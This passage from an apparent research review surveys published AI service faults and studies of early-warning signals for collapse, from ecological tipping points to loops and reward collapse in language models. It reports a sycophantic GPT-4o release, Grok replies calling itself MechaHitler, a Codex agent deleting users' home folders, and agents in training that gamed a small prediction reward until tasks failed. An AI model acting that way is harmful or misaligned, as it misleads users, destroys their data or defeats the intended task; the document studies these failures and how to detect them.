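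The durations below run from the first release of a fault to its repair. For the misrouted requests, the end date is when Anthropic finished the repair on Bedrock, which FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* (2025) gives as 18 September.

| Service and fault | Began | What it affected | Who noticed | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 Apr 2025 | All GPT-4o users once the rollout was complete | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | 29 Apr | 5 |
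| Grok: unauthorised prompt change | 14 May 2025 | Replies on X | Not stated; replies were public | By 15 May | Under 2 |
| Grok: obsolete instructions | 7 Jul 2025 | Replies on X | xAI, the next morning | 8 Jul (bot disabled) | 0.7 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Users | 4 Sep; 18 Sep on Bedrock | 30; 44 |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 Aug 2025 | Some Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests | Users | 2 Sep | 8 |
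| Claude: compiler bug | 26 Aug 2025 | Some requests, mainly Haiku 3.5 | Users | 5 Sep | 10 |
| Codex: missing library settings | 1 Oct 2025 | Users with certain software setups | One user | 9 Jan 2026 | 100 |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 Mar 2026 | Everyone who kept the default | Users | 7 Apr | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour | Users | 10 Apr | 15 |
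| Claude Code: length limit | 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Code users on three models | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 20 Apr | 4 |

Most of the faults that ended within five days were recognisable from a single reply. For example, a chatbot calling itself MechaHitler is clearly faulty, even without a baseline for comparison. It is much harder to tell that a coding agent has become somewhat more forgetful since last week, because good agents also make mistakes. The length limit was subtle too, but Anthropic was already looking for causes when it took effect.

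The last column combines the detection delay with the time a company needed to find the cause and decide what to do. For example, users complained soon after Anthropic lowered the default effort, but the company spent most of the 34 days trying to keep the new setting.

Outright failures get a much faster response. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about a tenth of requests to several Claude models began to fail. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the company posted its first notice six minutes later, and the errors ended in about two hours. Failed requests are easier to detect than poor answers because they produce errors that software can count.

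Status pages don't always distinguish failed requests from worse answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice from 27 November, concerns failed requests, although its title could equally describe worse answers. When OpenAI opened the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, it first reported only a potential issue, without giving a cause or the share of traffic affected. Counting such notices would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often answer quality falls.

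### One destructive command

An agent can also do serious damage in a single step without any change in its usual performance. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6, working in Codex, had deleted users' files. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had usually tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal folder, and then mistakenly deleted the personal folder itself. This happened most often when the user had given Codex full access to the machine and had switched off both the sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach, and an automatic review of its actions.

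For the user, the service failed disastrously with a single command, but the model may have been no worse that day than the day before. If an agent makes such a mistake once in 100,000 sessions, its average score is almost the same as if it never did, and a few hundred test tasks will almost certainly miss the problem. Reverting to an earlier version of the model doesn't restore the lost files. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the number of sessions, so it is unknown how common the mistake was or whether earlier models made it less often.

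No one can predict when such an accident will happen, but the harness can check whether an agent has full access and no sandbox before it starts work. The 2025 Codex investigation had already found a related danger. When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated it, so an interruption between the two steps could lose the contents.

### What the published cases leave out

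Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these ten faults, because a fault enters the record only if somebody notices it, finds the cause and publishes it. The Codex library fault escaped one thorough search and might never have been found if a user had not investigated. A small fault that the next update happens to remove leaves no record. The same bias affects durations, since a fault that lasts longer has more time to attract complaints. A company that explains its failures in detail may also look less reliable than one that publishes nothing.

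Most of the accounts come from the companies responsible. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it deliberately lowered the default effort to shorten waiting times and make usage limits last longer. The statements are consistent with that change if they refer only to the model, but Claude Code users get the model and the harness together. Fortune (2026) predicted that the April report would add to speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Neither the company's stated reasons nor the speculation settles whether it was.

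The dates are easier to check than the motives, because Anthropic gives version numbers for some repairs. But InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the safety filters on Claude Fable 5 affect its scores and that Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Outside tests run a month apart may therefore measure different services.

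Users were right to complain in August 2025 and March 2026, but complaints alone don't prove that a model has declined. In September 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, praise for the model gave way to complaints that it had become less intelligent, as the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026). Users suspected a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits, and some in China believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker model. The article contains no measurements of Astra's quality before and after the alleged decline. It also notes that such complaints follow every major release to some degree, which makes them weak evidence that any particular model has declined. People may simply move on to harder work after the first impressive demonstrations.

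The article recommends a web page that asks the model for random numbers and guesses from the pattern of its answers which GPT model is responding. If the method works, it could test the suspicion that a weaker model is answering, but not whether Astra itself had got worse. Complaints are more useful when engineers can trace them. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex to link each report to the exact conversation and the hardware that ran it, and Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made its repairs possible.

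All ten faults in the table began with a change to the service. This fits the view that updates are a major cause of sudden failure, but it also reflects how engineers search. They go through recent changes, find one that explains the symptoms and write it up. A decline caused by longer conversations or more complicated setups doesn't start on the date of a particular change. The Codex team found signs of such a decline only because it also studied how people's use of the product had changed.

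## Early-warning signals in dynamical systems research

Most of the faults in the incident reports were found only after they had begun to affect users. Ecologists and climate scientists have the same problem with lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents, which can change little for decades and then collapse. They have looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a detailed model of each system, and their main candidate is critical slowing down.

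### A model with one threshold

The simplest model of a tipping point has a state x and a condition m that changes slowly:

dx/dt = m − x².

The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. If m = 1, x stays constant at two values, 1 and −1. The state at 1 is stable because x falls when it is slightly above 1 and rises when it is slightly below. Near −1 the directions are reversed, so any small push sends x further away. The threshold is therefore −1, and x recovers from a push that leaves it above −1 but falls without limit if pushed below.

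For other positive values of m, the stable state is √m and the threshold is −√m. As m falls, the two move closer together until they meet at m = 0. When m is negative, x has no equilibrium and collapses. Mathematicians call this change a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

A real system usually lands in some other state. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly longer equation that has such a state: dx/dt = x − x³/3 − μ. As μ rises from 0 to 2/3, the stable state slides from 1.73 to 1, and then x drops to −2. Lowering μ to just below 2/3 doesn't undo the drop, because the lower state is stable there too, and x jumps back up only when μ has fallen to −2/3. This is why removing the cause of a collapse often fails to reverse it.

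### Why recovery slows down

Suppose a small disturbance moves x a distance y from its stable state in the first model. Substituting x = √m + y gives dy/dt = −2√m·y − y², and for small y the last term is negligible. That leaves

dy/dt = −ry, with r = 2√m.

The disturbance halves every 0.69/r units of time, where r is the recovery rate. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, r falls from 2 to 0.2, so the halving time grows from 0.35 to 3.5. The recovery rate is zero at the threshold.

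Observers can rarely wait for one clean disturbance, but most systems receive small random shocks all the time. If s is the strength of the shocks, they add s² to the variance of x per unit of time, while recovery removes 2r times the current variance. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2r).

Slower recovery also makes x resemble its own recent past. Over an interval d, an old displacement shrinks by a factor of exp(−rd) and new shocks supply the rest, so for readings d apart

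correlation = exp(−rd).

| m | Recovery rate r | Variance, relative to m = 1 | Correlation at d = 1 | Correlation at d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.000 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.002 |

With one reading per unit of time, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.82. With one every 30 units, which is roughly a monthly test if the unit is a day, it stays near zero because each disturbance dies out long before the next reading. Collecting more readings hardly helps. The random error of a correlation estimated from n readings is about 1/√n, so it would take some 650,000 readings to distinguish the last figure in the table from zero.

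The variance doesn't depend on the interval between readings, so sparse readings can still show it rising. But twelve independent readings estimate a variance only to within about 40 percent, so a year of monthly readings might reveal a tenfold rise but could easily miss a doubling.

A rise in variance is also ambiguous, because doubling the shock strength s² has the same effect on variance as halving the recovery rate r. But stronger shocks leave the correlation unchanged, so Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, accept a warning only if variance and correlation rise together. An observer with sparse readings has no usable correlation and so can't tell whether the system is weakening or the shocks are getting stronger.

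The table also assumes very weak shocks. With s = 0.1 and m = 1, the typical displacement is 0.05 and the threshold is 2 away. At m = 0.01, the typical displacement is 0.16 and the threshold is only 0.2 away. A shock would almost certainly have pushed x over the threshold before m got that low, so the last and clearest part of the signal would not appear.

### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes of tipping. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a condition changes slowly until the system's stable state disappears, as when m falls to zero. Of the three, this is the one that critical slowing down can signal in advance.

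In noise-induced tipping, m stays constant and a chance run of shocks pushes x past −√m. The recovery rate also stays constant, so there is no slowdown to detect beforehand. Lenton (2011) likewise distinguishes approaching climate bifurcations, which may give warning, from purely noise-driven shifts, which don't.

In rate-induced tipping, the stable state moves faster than the system can follow. Suppose m stays at 1 while the stable state and the threshold both move upwards at speed v. The state x lags behind the stable state, which brings it closer to the threshold. If z is the position of x relative to the midpoint between the two, the equation becomes dz/dt = (m − v) − z², so x can keep up only while v is below m. With m = 1, it keeps up at v = 0.9 and collapses at v = 1.1. Yet if the motion were frozen at any moment, the stable state would be as strong as ever, with r = 2.

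Ashwin and colleagues found a limit on the rate of change in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. They changed the settings for how much sunlight the planet reflects between the same two values each time, but at different rates. The temperature returned to its stable state when the rate was 0.18 per year, but kept moving away from it at 0.19.

They conclude that there is no reason to expect the usual signals before noise-induced or rate-induced tipping, except in some rate-induced cases. In the example above, the rate of recovery relative to the moving midpoint is 2√(m − v). If v rises slowly towards m, this rate falls towards zero and disturbances last longer, but if v jumps from 0 to 1.1, this gradual slowing does not occur.

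Real cases can combine all three. A falling m brings the threshold closer, and then an ordinary shock pushes the system past it. Slowing down can show that the risk has risen, but when the system crosses the threshold depends on the shock.

### Experiments and early successes

The review *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) popularized the idea. Experiments with lasers and nerve cells had already shown critical slowing down at bifurcations. The review illustrates the effect with a simulated population under harvest. When the maximum harvest rate rose from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse, the standard deviation of the population increased from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90.

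Scheffer and colleagues also describe a more direct test: disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. A tiny push is enough and carries little risk of causing the collapse. The recovery time doesn't depend on the strength of the background shocks, so it avoids the ambiguity of the variance.

Ecologists have since tested the signals on living systems that they deliberately pushed towards a threshold. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews this work, including an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a whole Wisconsin lake until the ecosystem shifted to a different state. According to the review, variance and correlation both rose as the lake approached that point.

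Evidence from systems outside controlled experiments was more mixed from the start. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight ancient abrupt climate changes, in which autocorrelation rose before every one. The variance of the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure, but doctors still found it very hard to predict seizures far in advance. Some upheavals in financial markets followed a rise in volatility, while others followed an unusual calm.

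The review also describes false alarms, which can arise by chance or because the shocks have changed. A signal can precede a steep but smooth change that reverses as soon as conditions do, so even a correct alarm does not necessarily mean that a catastrophe is coming.

### The trouble with starting from a collapse

Ditlevsen and Johnsen doubted the climate cases. If the correlation rises while the variance doesn't, the shocks must have weakened in exact proportion to the recovery rate, which would be a strange coincidence. They looked for both signals in a Greenland ice core that records the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of abrupt warmings during the last ice age. They found no significant rise in variance and correlation before any of them. The times between the warmings were also consistent with events occurring at random, regardless of when the last one happened. They concluded that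 noise had caused the warmings and that hoping to predict such events might be wishful thinking.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argued that any study of past collapses can go wrong if researchers choose systems because they collapsed and then look for a signal in the records. The title refers to a similar mistake in a Californian trial, where the prosecution argued that fewer than one person in 12 million would match a witness's description. A match doesn't make a suspect guilty, because a city of millions may contain several innocent people who match.

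Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept birth and death conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a bifurcation. They selected the 266 runs in which it had collapsed by chance. Before the collapse, variance and correlation tended to rise, often much more than in the runs as a whole. A researcher who had only those 266 records would have found apparent warnings of a bifurcation when none was approaching.

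The collapse itself produces the false signal. The population needs a quick series of losses to cross the threshold against a strong pull back to normal. Readings from that series are far from the average and close to one another, which raises both statistics. Counting these alarms as successes is misleading, even though the populations did die out, because the populations were still likely to recover at the moment of the alarm, and the selected records leave out similar excursions that ended in recovery.

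A method that fitted a specific model of an approaching fold gave no false signals in the 266 runs, though Boettiger and Hastings don't regard it as immune. Experiments with many copies of a system avoid the problem because researchers also count the copies that survive. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings found that common signals can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

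### The record in the field

The largest survey of the evidence, *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024), found 229 papers since 2004 that had tried early-warning signals on real data. About 68 percent reported a positive result and 3 percent a negative one. Most of the rest reported mixed results.

Dakos and colleagues say that early-warning signals detected a tipping point almost 70 percent of the times they were used. But the figure is the share of papers counted as positive, and a paper could count as positive without testing the signals on any system that stayed stable. It therefore gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. They also caution that most of the studies applied the signals in hindsight to a known tipping point, that many used simple or laboratory systems, and that journals prefer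 positive results.

The choice of signals gives another reason for doubt. The papers used 65 different signals, 44 of which appear in only one paper. The rarely used signals mostly came with positive results, while the common ones, such as variance and correlation, had mixed results. Some of the rare signals may suit their systems better, but researchers who can choose among many signals after the fact will also find one that fits.

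Shallow lakes are the standard ecological example of a fold, so the signals should work there if they work anywhere in nature. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. This doesn't contradict the Wisconsin experiment, in which researchers chose the lake, controlled the pressure on it and knew what to measure, advantages that someone monitoring an ordinary lake doesn't have.

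Because of such failures, Dakos and colleagues propose a more modest use of early-warning signals. Researchers can use satellite records to compare how quickly many similar forests recover and give priority to the slowest, rather than try to estimate how close one forest is to collapse. Such a ranking can be useful even if nobody knows where the threshold lies.

### Detectors that learn from examples

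Machine-learning models can look for features of a record other than variance and correlation. Training them requires many examples of collapse, which few real systems provide, so several groups use simulated ones. They rely on the fact that very different systems behave alike near a threshold. In *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network called EWSNet this way and reported that it reliably predicted known transitions in climate records and ecological populations. Three of EWSNet's developers also worked on the later, sceptical study of lakes.

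Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2023), in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*, applied machine learning to abrupt climate shifts. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, designed a detector for readings taken at irregular intervals, which the standard methods can't handle. But a detector trained on simulations can learn only the patterns in those simulations, and a test on known transitions is open to Boettiger and Hastings's objection.

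*Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025) avoided both problems by using a real system with thousands of parts. In r/place, a Reddit event, users drew pictures on a shared canvas, and each user could recolour one pixel every five minutes. In 2022, 10.4 million people took part over three and a half days, and groups often attacked one another's pictures. Falmagne and colleagues counted a picture as having tipped when more than 35 percent of its pixels differed from its usual appearance and this share was six times its average over the previous three hours.

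They computed 24 measures of each picture, 19 of them with a seven-hour history, and trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the time left until a transition. On 2022 pictures held out of training, the program detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent. It did far better than variance, the best of the standard signals. When they trained it on all of 2022 and tested it on the 2023 event, its performance fell only slightly.

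Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent, most alarms can be false. Suppose 1 percent of readings fall within the 20 minutes before a transition. Out of 10,000 readings, the program would flag 50 of the 100 in that window and 366 of the other 9,900, so about one alarm in eight would be correct.

Performance also varied widely from picture to picture. With a 20-minute horizon, the program had an AUROC above 0.8 for 41 percent of transitions but did no better than chance for 27 percent. With a one-hour horizon, the figures were 27 and 38 percent. Some pictures may show no warning signs. Before other transitions, Falmagne and colleagues found strong slowing down, sometimes after a milder phase in which the picture recovered faster than usual. An observer who expected only slowing down would have taken the faster recovery as a good sign.

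An early version of the program used calm itself as a predictor, because a transition by definition had to follow a calm period. Falmagne and colleagues fixed this by giving the program only readings that followed a calm period. The same problem could arise for anyone who defines a collapse as a drop from good performance.

### How slowly conditions must change

All the formulas for variance and correlation assume that conditions barely change while the system recovers. Clarke and colleagues tested how much change is tolerable. They measured it with ε, the system's response time divided by the time over which conditions change. They simulated the equation with two stable states, raising μ steadily and stopping at 0.6, shortly before the threshold at 2/3. They checked whether trends in variance and correlation could distinguish these runs from others in which μ stayed at 0.

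Even with the best choice of window, the stretch of data used to compute each value, the trends were useful only when ε was below about 0.1. With a poor choice, the limit could fall below 0.01. For a system that takes a day to respond, the trends would therefore be useful only if conditions changed over at least ten days, and perhaps over more than a hundred.

Many systems of practical interest don't meet this condition. Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate that, under current global warming, ε is 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest, 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet.

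One way around this problem is to take readings in many places at once instead of over time. In the simulations, the variance across space still gave some warning at an ε of about 1, and it raised fewer false alarms when conditions were moving away from the threshold. But the places must be loosely connected, because if a disturbance in one spreads across the whole region, the readings all rise and fall together and amount to a single reading. Neither method works for a tightly connected system under rapid change.

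### What a system needs for the signals to work

Most of the failures above have identifiable causes, which suggests what to check before relying on critical slowing down:

- The system returns to a stable state after small disturbances, and that return weakens gradually on the way to the threshold. This takes knowledge of the system. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that some abrupt shifts occur without slowing down and that some slowing down occurs without an abrupt shift.
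- Conditions change at least ten times more slowly than the system responds, unless there are many loosely connected parts to compare.
- The shocks are small, frequent and steady in strength. Dakos and colleagues suggest computing the same statistics for the outside influence, such as rainfall, where the system doesn't itself affect it. If they rise there too, the warning probably comes from the shocks.
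- Readings are close enough together. In the first model, an interval of about 1.3 separates m = 1 from m = 0.01 most clearly, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.77. At an interval of 10 the higher correlation is only 0.14, and it takes more than 200 readings to distinguish that from zero.
- The readings include whatever is slowing down. In a system with many variables, typically only one combination of them loses its recovery at the threshold, and a score that doesn't depend on that combination will stay flat.
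- The analyst has allowed for regular cycles. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, studied a model that jumps between two states in every cycle until the jumps stop. The best warning was a change in the timing of the jumps within the cycle.
- Someone has counted the false alarms in comparable systems that did not collapse.

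Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that even under these conditions the signals don't directly give a date. The first model allows a forecast if m falls at a constant rate, because r² = 4m, so r² also falls at a constant rate. If r² drops from 4 to 2 in 50 days, it will reach zero after another 50. The forecast fails if m starts to fall faster, and a large enough shock can tip the system before r² reaches zero.

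## Tests of early warning in language models and agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tried to predict failures of language models and agents from earlier measurements. Some used general statistics that might work for many kinds of collapse, and others used a quantity tied to one known type of failure. In a fair test, researchers set the alarm threshold before looking at the outcomes and count false alarms in systems that did not fail.

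### Slowing down in conversations

The closest thing to a test of critical slowing down in dialogue used conversations between people. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) analysed 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, of which 389 ended in a personal attack and 263 stayed civil. It computed the variance and autocorrelation of measures such as how far the participants' word choices diverged, over windows of five turns.

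The trends in variance differed by only 0.20 to 0.36 standard deviations between discussions that derailed and those that didn't. If the trends are normally distributed, an observer using them to guess which of two discussions, one from each group, had derailed would be right 56 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. These figures overstate the practical value, because the study measured the trend over the last five turns before the attack, and someone following a live discussion wouldn't know which turns those were.

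*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studied conversations in which users try to make a language model contradict itself. It fitted a survival model, which estimates the time until an event, and found that abrupt changes of subject raised the risk of inconsistency far more than gradual ones. A monitor based on the survival model warned of most failures several turns before the first inconsistent answer, with false alerts that the paper calls modest. The monitor responds to the abrupt changes themselves, not to the language model recovering more slowly from them.

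### Does a crowded memory give warning?

An agent that keeps writing notes about its own work may end up with notes so alike that a search can't tell them apart. If the notes become similar slowly and accuracy falls only later, their similarity would be an early warning. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, tested this idea. Their main measure was the average similarity of all pairs of notes,

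ρ = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j,

where n is the number of notes and eᵢ is a vector that represents the meaning of note i. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Thirteen further statistics covered such things as each note's distance from its nearest neighbour and how often different searches returned the same notes.

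The researchers took their data from another team's archive of 805 saved memories from 154 runs and 13 memory methods. Before loading the accuracy figures, they registered the statistics, the direction that would count as deterioration and the criterion for success. A program then located the first downward turn in each run's accuracy and the first deterioration in each statistic. The lead is the number of tasks between these two points.

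No statistic met the criterion, and ρ had a median lead of zero. The best candidate, the distance to the nearest neighbour, had a median lead of 50 tasks. Its p-value was 0.005, but rose to 0.105 after correction for the 28 tests in the analysis.

The study could easily have missed a real lead, though. Only 82 runs had usable data, and the program found both turns in at most 18 of them for any statistic, and in only seven for ρ. Even if all seven had shown a positive lead, a simple sign test would have given a p-value of 1/128, or 0.008, which is above the threshold of about 0.002 for a single success among 28 tests.

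To get more comparisons, Gupta and colleagues also measured leads from the checkpoint just after the highest accuracy. The distance to the nearest neighbour turned 50 tasks before that checkpoint, but so did the simple count of notes. The definition is also loose, because even a score that only fluctuates has a highest point followed by a lower one. In a separate comparison of 108 runs, changes in accuracy came before changes in the memory 63 percent of the time and after them 31 percent of the time.

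They then trained two classifiers on the archive to forecast whether accuracy would soon fall below that of an agent without memory, and applied them unchanged to new runs of up to 5,000 simulated crafting tasks. Each classifier made forecasts for three time spans at every checkpoint. The table shows the share of forecasts that raised an alarm.

| Classifier | Stable memories (false alarms) | After success had fallen to zero |
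|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 43.8% | 36.1% |
| Both together | 56.9% | 18% |

The alarms were more common in healthy runs than after a total failure, so the absence of an alarm was a better sign of failure than an alarm. The right-hand column measures detection rather than early warning, and all of its forecasts come from 12 checkpoints in one run, so the 18 percent may not hold for other collapses. The new runs were also a hard test because their tasks, models and memory designs all differed from those in the archive.

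### A collapse that token counts predicted

Performance in that run collapsed because the agent's memory outgrew the model's input limit. The agent's harness put the whole memory into every prompt, and the model, gpt-5.4-mini, accepted at most 272,000 tokens of input. The memory held 258,952 tokens after 2,000 tasks and 291,064 after 2,250. From then on, the model's service rejected the prompts as too long, and every test task failed.

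The memory grew at a nearly constant rate. A straight line through the first two checkpoints, at tasks 250 and 500, reaches the limit at task 2,055. The actual crossing, interpolated between the later checkpoints, was at about task 2,102. An operator could therefore have forecast the failure about 1,600 tasks ahead, with an error of 47 tasks. The classifiers' inputs included the token count but not the model's limit.

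The run is a weak example of a good agent that suddenly fails, because the agent solved only 4 to 8 percent of the test tasks (two to four out of 50) before the collapse. With a true success rate of 6 percent, about one round in 22 would have no successes by chance, so the first zero alone would not have proved that anything had changed, but the rejection messages proved it immediately. The token forecast doesn't depend on how well the agent performs, so it should work equally well for a capable agent with the same design.

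The three memory designs with a size limit showed no such collapse with either of the two models Gupta and colleagues tried. They ran each design only once per model, with the tasks in a single order, so they could have missed a slow decline.

### Warning before a loop begins

Language models sometimes repeat a passage until they reach the length limit. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, used this failure to measure how much detection and early warning differ. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and capped each answer at 4,096 tokens. On the main test set, between 3 and 9 percent of the answers looped, depending on the model. A stronger language model marked the first token of each loop as the onset, and people checked its labels on the test answers.

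The PREWARN protocol evaluates a monitor that gives every token a risk score as the model writes. On one set of answers, it finds the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a chosen limit, here 5 percent of healthy answers. It then applies that threshold to a new set of answers and checks whether the first alarm in each looping answer comes before or after the loop begins.

The usual scores don't measure this timing. Looping answers always reach the 4,096-token limit, and healthy ones rarely do. A rule that raises an alarm at the last token of any answer that reaches the limit therefore has an AUROC of about 0.999 for all three models. Yet its median alarm comes about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop begins, and it never gives early warning. Accuracy is also misleading, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right for 91 to 97 percent of answers.

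De Negri and colleagues also trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to respond from 256 tokens before the onset. The table gives the results for the simplest version, which detected at least 99 percent of the loops in every model. "Random alarms" are alarms at random tokens with the same false-alarm budget.

| Model | First alarm before onset, probe | First alarm before onset, random alarms | Median first alarm, probe |
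|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

More elaborate probes, which need extra computation, increased the median lead on Apertus to as much as 232 tokens. On Mistral, even the best probe was typically 44 tokens late. The Mistral probes flagged tokens about as often long before a loop as just before it, so Mistral's activations may contain little sign of a loop until it starts. Simple measures of repetition or of the model's confidence did little better than random alarms on any model, because neither changes much until the text starts repeating.

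A lead of 137 tokens is roughly a hundred words. No person could react in that time, but software could stop the answer and start again. Restarting would have to take little compute, because most alarms would be false. Out of 10,000 answers from Apertus, about 320 would loop, and the probe would flag about 210 of them in time. It would also flag about 540 answers that would not have looped.

The early warnings did not carry over well to new kinds of prompts. On programming contest problems and medical questions, which the training data did not include, the share of the simple probe's first alarms that came before the onset fell to 20 percent for Llama and 12 percent for Mistral. The original signal may have come partly from answer length, since loops in Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy answer would have ended.

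Longer leads are possible if the operator accepts more false alarms. De Negri and colleagues describe Duan and colleagues' detector for reasoning models, which caught 64 to 76 percent of loops early, with leads of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. Its false-alarm rate was 24 to 34 percent.

The same problem has appeared in medicine. In an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues, Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. This fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for those made before doctors had ordered the first related test or treatment. Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from data showing that doctors already suspected sepsis.

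### Collapse during training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a warning rule for a collapse that occurs during an agent's training. The collapse comes from a feedback loop through updates to the model's weights. An ordinary deployed model receives no such updates, so the finding is not evidence about deployment.

The agents learned household tasks in a text-based simulation. The training method scored each attempt against others at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Wang added a small reward based on how well the agent predicted what it would see next. When every attempt in a group fails, these small rewards can be almost the only difference between the attempts. Suppose four attempts fail, and two receive 0.01 and two receive 0.03. The average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so their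 scores are −1 and +1. The scores would be the same if all four rewards were ten times smaller.

Even a tiny reward for prediction can therefore dominate training. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, and ended up with almost perfect predictions but a success rate of zero.

Wang's rule, which follows from this mechanism, raises an alarm once the agent's choices have become less random, its predictions are at least 95 percent accurate and its attempts last at least 95 percent of the allowed time. Wang set the thresholds using four collapses and then applied the rule once to 14 other runs. Three of those runs collapsed, and the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps beforehand. The 11 healthy runs produced at most one false alarm. A full run of 150 steps took about 18 to 24 hours, so the warnings came roughly two to ten hours ahead.

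The combination mattered because randomness alone would have been misleading. In one healthy run, randomness fell very low just before the success rate jumped from 28 to 59 percent.

Three successes are still few, since a rule that caught only half of all collapses would catch three out of three one time in eight. Wang never scored the rule on five collapses that finished later. The rule also doesn't cover a different kind of collapse in a larger model, where the attempts did not run to the time limit. The shortest warning may also have come too late to help. Nothing Wang tried restored a collapsed agent, and in the main run, performance began to fall about 40 steps before it reached zero.

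Two studies of small networks looked for more general signs before sudden jumps in training error. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026), various statistics of the error curve gave early warning of 19 to 23 of the 23 jumps. The minimum error, one of the simplest statistics, gave early warning of all 23.

*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) studied a network with only 241 parameters. A measure of how much a disturbance can grow before it dies out gave no warning of the first two jumps, but gave 10 to 45 steps' warning of later ones. The study also tracked the largest eigenvalue of the training update, which approaches 1 when a system slows down before a bifurcation. This eigenvalue stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout and did not differ systematically between stable and unstable stretches.

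### The claim that some collapses give no warning

Truong and Truong argue that for a large class of systems, the usual signs of slowing down cannot appear. Their model is a list of probabilities, one for each possible output. Each round raises every probability to the power α, rescales the results, and then spreads a share β of the total evenly over all outputs. When α is above 1, common outputs become more common. Once α passes 1/(1 − β), one output dominates. With 50 outputs and β = 0.003, about 70 percent of the entropy, a measure of variety, disappears in a single jump at this threshold.

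They infer from the jump that there is no warning. But they also accept that recovery can slow before a fold bifurcation, which also ends in a jump, and their own stability condition implies slower recovery near the threshold.

A weaker version of the claim is sound. An operator who watches only the entropy could miss the slowdown, because entropy barely responds to small disturbances when the distribution is nearly even. If one of the 50 outputs becomes 10 percent more common than it should be, entropy falls by about 0.003 percent. The frequencies of individual outputs would show the disturbance much more clearly. The experiments also showed two stable states when α was between 97 and 100 percent of the threshold. In that range, a large enough shock can cause the collapse before α reaches the threshold.

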